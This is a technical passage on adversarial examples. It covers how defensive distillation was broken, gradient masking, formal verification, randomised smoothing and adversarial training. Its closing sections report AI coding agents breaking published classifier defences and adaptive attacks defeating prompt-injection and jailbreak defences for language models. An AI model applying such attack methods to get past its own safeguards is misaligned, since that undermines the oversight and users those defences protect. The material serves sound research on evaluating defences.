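The best-known case of a misleading failed search is defensive distillation, a defence that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016. It adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax function:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all classes j)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 normally give 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, but at a temperature of 100 they give 34.0%, 33.3% and 32.7%. The defence has four steps:

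1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training pictures and record its probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities instead of the original labels, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

The recorded probabilities were meant to stop the second network from fitting its training data too closely, and so remove the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. In the first results, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. On handwritten digits, it was 91% at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

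Carlini and Wagner then trained their own distilled networks at a temperature of 100 and ran their targeted attacks on them. The attacks reached the target class every time under all three distance measures. The table compares the average change needed to reach a random target class on these networks with the earlier results for ordinary networks.

| Images | Measure | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
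|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | L0 | 16 | 19 |
| Digits | L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| Digits | L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This is a little too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 change nearly doubled, to 0.60. But spread over a small colour photograph, that is still a typical change of less than 3 brightness levels out of 255. On digits, they varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest example their attack could find. Raising the temperature made the old attacks fail more often but did not move the errors further away.

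### How the gradients disappeared

During training, the softmax function divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger in order to give confident answers. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. The division stops when the network goes into use, but the logits stay large.

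Logits this large make the probabilities of the wrong classes round to zero, as in the earlier example of multiplied logits. An attack that computes its gradient from the probabilities then gets a gradient of zero, which gives no direction for changing the input.

This scaling alone does not move the decision boundaries. In the bus example, the margin of school bus over ostrich would rise from 4 to 400, but each change to a pixel would also shift the margin 100 times as much. An attack on the logit margin would therefore still have a clear gradient to follow towards "ostrich" and would reach it with a change of the same size.

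Dividing the logits by the temperature before computing the probabilities also fixed the search by Szegedy and colleagues, without changing its loss. The search would not have needed this fix in exact arithmetic, because cross-entropy keeps a strong gradient even when the target is improbable. But a program that computes the probability first loses that gradient to rounding.

Vanishing gradients do not explain every failure. The fast gradient sign method still did badly after the same division, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why. They also point out that the version of the saliency map attack that uses logits gives equal weight to changes in every class's logit. It may therefore reject a pixel that helps the target because the pixel also raises the logit of a class that is very unlikely to be chosen. They argue that larger logits make this worse, but multiplying all logits by the same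 number would not change the ranking of pixels, so the distilled network must also have differed in some other way.

Carlini and Wagner broke the defence a second time without using its gradients. They made targeted examples on an ordinary network and required the target class to lead by a set margin in the logits. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary digit networks once the margin reached 20. Transfer to a distilled network required a margin of 40. They advise anyone proposing a defence to test it with both a strong direct attack and high-confidence examples from an undefended model.

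### Other defences with hidden gradients

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* describes gradient masking as a property of defences that make useful gradients hard to find, intentionally or not. Such defences often fail against gradient-free attacks, examples transferred from other models, or white-box attacks adapted to the defence. CERT/CC warns that hiding the gradient does not work against an attacker who expects this defence.

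*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives several examples of this. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, found that seven relied on hidden gradients, and got around all seven. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, published between 2018 and 2020.

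Standard attacks have also exposed many overestimates of robustness. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight.

If a transfer attack works better than a white-box attack, the gradients may be misleading, because the white-box attacker has strictly more information. *Fluently Lying* (2026) applies this check to an object detector with an unusual design. Transferred examples had almost no effect on the detector, while white-box attacks had a strong effect, which suggests that its gradients were informative. Passing this check does not show that the attack found every error, and the paper leaves a full run of AutoAttack to future work.

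Researchers have repeated the mistake with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against prompts that get around a model's restrictions or against hostile instructions inserted into its input. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

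### Ruling out one target class at a time

Only a proof can put a lower limit on the distance to an error. To show that no change within the budget makes the classifier mislabel a bus, the proof must cover every allowed picture and every wrong class:

the lowest value of zₛ(x + δ) − zₜ(x + δ), over all δ within the budget, is above zero for every t

A general guarantee for a picture requires a separate bound for each wrong class, which means nine bounds for a classifier with ten classes and 999 for ImageNet. If any bound is missing, the classifier may still have a guarantee against particular targets, but not a general one for that picture.

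The earlier example with two input values shows how this can happen. Its logits were 3 for s, 2 + x₁ for a and 2 × x₂ for b. With an L2 budget of 1.2, the logit of a can reach 3.2, which is 0.2 above that of s, so an untargeted attack can succeed. The logit of b can reach only 2.4, which is 0.6 below that of s, so no search within this budget can find an input classified as b.

In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) call such a guarantee targeted robustness. Their example is a car that reads traffic lights. Its maker may need proof that the car never mistakes a red light for green, but may be able to tolerate it mistaking green for yellow.

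If s stays ahead of t, the classifier can't output t, but it may never output t even where s falls behind. Suppose the target is b, an input x can vary from −1 to 1, and the logits are 3 for s, 2 + 2x for a and 2 + 1.5x for b. At x = 1, the logit for b is 3.5, which is higher than the logit for s, so a proof based on the margin between s and b fails. But the classifier never outputs b, because a is ahead of b whenever x is above zero and s is ahead of b everywhere else. A complete test for a targeted example has to compare t with every other class at the same point.

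### Exact solvers

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we know which case applies to each ReLU, the whole network reduces to a linear function. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear conditions, can then decide whether any allowed input puts t ahead of s. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

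Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It first finds values that satisfy the linear conditions, even if they violate the ReLU rule, and then repairs the ReLUs one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. After splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, it could often work out which case applied to all the others. It is still very slow in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

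Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network, with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs. They chose five input points and five L-infinity limits on the change to each input, from 0.01 to 0.1. For three of the points, Reluplex proved that no change up to 0.1 altered the network's advice. For the other two, it found changes that altered the advice at 0.05 and proved that none existed at 0.025. For the slowest of the points, the proof took 6 seconds at a limit of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. The implementation used rounded numbers, so the results were not proofs in the strictest sense.

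Gopinath and colleagues used the solver Reluplex to examine whole regions around groups of similar inputs, with one query for each wrong class. They tried the highest-scoring wrong class first, because the solver usually finds an error faster than it proves there is none. Of the 40 densest regions for an ACAS Xu network, they reported 18 as safe against every wrong class. In nine more, the solver ruled out some wrong classes and ran out of time on the rest. It found inputs that the network misclassified in six regions and reached no conclusion in three. The paper doesn't report outcomes for the other four.

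A partial guarantee can therefore result from either a lack of computing time or a real error. Gopinath and colleagues also defined each of the 18 safe regions by L2 distance, but Reluplex could only handle L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. With five inputs and the same radius, Reluplex checked only about 5% of each region's volume.

### Faster bounds and larger networks

Most later tools calculate limits on the outputs before they split anything into cases. Suppose the lead of s over t is

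1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Each ReLU can reach 1, so a crude estimate puts the lowest possible lead at 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. But the two ReLUs cannot both reach 1 for the same x. A better method bounds each ReLU from above with a straight line, here 0.5(x + 1) and 0.5(1 − x). These add up to 1 for every x, so the lead is always at least 0.5 and t is impossible. If the lines are too loose, the tool splits the problem at a ReLU and calculates new limits for each half.

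This combination, called bound propagation with branch and bound, is the core of α,β-CROWN. The tool won the 2025 edition of an annual contest for network verifiers, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. To earn the points for a robustness proof, it had to rule out every possible target class.

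The 2025 benchmarks ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to classifiers for small photographs and VGG-16, an ImageNet network with about 138 million weights. VGG-16 is far larger than the 2017 networks, but a network's inclusion in the contest does not mean that the tools could prove much about it. The time limits for all the questions in one benchmark could total at most six hours. Each question also concerns a limited set of inputs, so a proof for one photograph and one budget does not cover the next photograph.

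Randomised smoothing offers a way to get guarantees for larger networks. It classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If a share pₛ of the noisy copies gets the source class and a share pₜ gets the target class, then t cannot overtake s within an L2 distance of

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pₛ) − Φ⁻¹(pₜ))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.5, and 80% of the copies are labelled "school bus", 15% "truck" and 0.1% "ostrich". The picture is then safe from "truck" up to a distance of 0.47 and from "ostrich" up to 0.98. For distances up to 0.7, a tester could therefore guarantee that the picture will not be labelled "ostrich", but not that it will still be labelled "school bus". The shares are estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than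 certainty.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that smoothing takes a lot of computation, and that the distances it guarantees are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. An attacker with an ordinary perturbation budget can therefore usually exceed these distances. An attack may still fail there, but nobody has ruled out that it could succeed.

### Adversarial training

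CERT/CC calls adversarial training the only well-tested defence for a model that must face hostile input, and adds that it does not guarantee safety. Zhang and colleagues write the usual version as a problem with two parts:

choose the weights that minimise the average, over training pictures, of the highest lossₛ(x′) that any x′ within the budget can produce

For each batch of pictures, the training program holds the weights fixed and runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent, that alters the pictures to raise the loss of the true class. It then holds the altered pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The network keeps changing, so the program has to search for new examples throughout training.

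The attack in this formula is untargeted. If it always found the highest loss, training would cover every wrong class and separate targets would be unnecessary. In practice, the search follows the gradient of cross-entropy, which favours wrong classes that are already likely. Training on bus images therefore probably produces more examples that the network classifies as trucks than as ostriches.

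The choice of target has mattered in practice when the attack takes only one step. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step untargeted examples could become more accurate on altered pictures than on ordinary ones. The attack used the true label to compute the change, and the network learned to infer the label from the change. Aiming at the least likely class avoids this, because the attack no longer needs the true label. Zhang and Evans also showed, using a cost matrix, that when only certain errors matter, training against those class pairs can protect better against those errors.

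*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training scales poorly with model size, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and does not carry over to kinds of change absent from training. For example, a network trained against small L-infinity changes may still be vulnerable to a sticker. Zhang and colleagues propose a version that gives less weight to the most damaging examples. If three altered pictures have losses of 0.5, 1 and 3, and the method's scaling constant is 1, their weights are 59%, 36% and 5%. This improves resistance to random changes, which is a different goal from resisting the most damaging change.

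Robust accuracy has improved but is still well below ordinary accuracy. On RobustBench, the main public ranking, the leading classifiers in 2024 kept about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. That figure counts every picture for which AutoAttack's search found no error, so the true share of safe pictures can only be the same or lower. The ranking also counts any wrong class as an error, so it does not show how hard it is to reach a particular one.

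### Retraining compared with a software patch

The patch for Heartbleed added the missing check on the message's length and left the rest of the library unchanged. Anyone can confirm that the patch works by sending the old exploit again, and can read the new code to see why no other false length will succeed.

Even in software, rerunning the exploit is not always enough to confirm a repair. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) points out that a repair may stop the original attack but fail against a later one. A patch can block one particular message without fixing the underlying fault, though programmers can often trace that fault to a few lines of code.

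Rerunning old examples on a retrained classifier is a much weaker test. The attacker computed them for the old weights, so they may fail simply because the weights have changed. Nakkiran's examples almost never fooled a freshly trained network, even one with no defence. A tester who reran saved examples like these on each new version would report a repair every time, even if nothing had been fixed. The only useful check is a new search against the new weights, and if that search finds nothing, the result has the same limitations as before. Retraining also affects every class pair, so the tester has to repeat the search for each pair they care about.

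### AI agents that test defences

A failed search is more informative if the searcher understood the defence and adapted to it, but experts have limited time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers and 24 simplified ones from a course for students. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered versions that keep the changes within a fixed limit, such as 8/255 for photographs. Any wrong class counts as an error. The agent breaks a defence if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

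The table shows the share of defences broken by agents based on three of Anthropic's Claude models and by the strongest combination of agents. The figures for Sonnet 3.7 come from an earlier version of the paper by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025).

| Agent | Course exercises | Published defences |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination | 87% | 37% |

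The course exercises use the same kinds of defence, rewritten to make the code easy to follow, so much of the gap between the columns reflects how hard the research code was to work with. The agent based on Sonnet 3.7 got 31 of the 51 published defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. It managed a one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. The agent never found a remedy when a defence's gradients existed but pointed in useless directions. The agents in the earlier version broke none of the 16 defences written for an old release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that the release did not have.

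Those 16 defences survived because of outdated software, which would not stop a patient human attacker. Partial failures can also go uncounted under the success threshold, so a classifier whose accuracy fell from 86% to 44% would count as unbroken.

Successful attacks are more informative than failed ones. In the earlier version, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. If an agent can break a defence at that price, the original test was probably too weak. But Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so a success in the benchmark does not settle whether the published method fails. The models might also have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates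 are a poor guide to what newer agents can do.

More recent tests have focused on language models. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three defences against hostile instructions hidden in a model's input, then wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents more than 30 known attack methods and let them develop new ones with a fixed amount of computing. Against one open model built to screen harmful requests, the best new method succeeded up to 80% of the time, while existing methods stayed below 50%. Testing with only the existing methods would have underestimated the model's failure rate by at least 30 percentage points. *Claudini* proposes testing every new defence against such agents before accepting it as robust.
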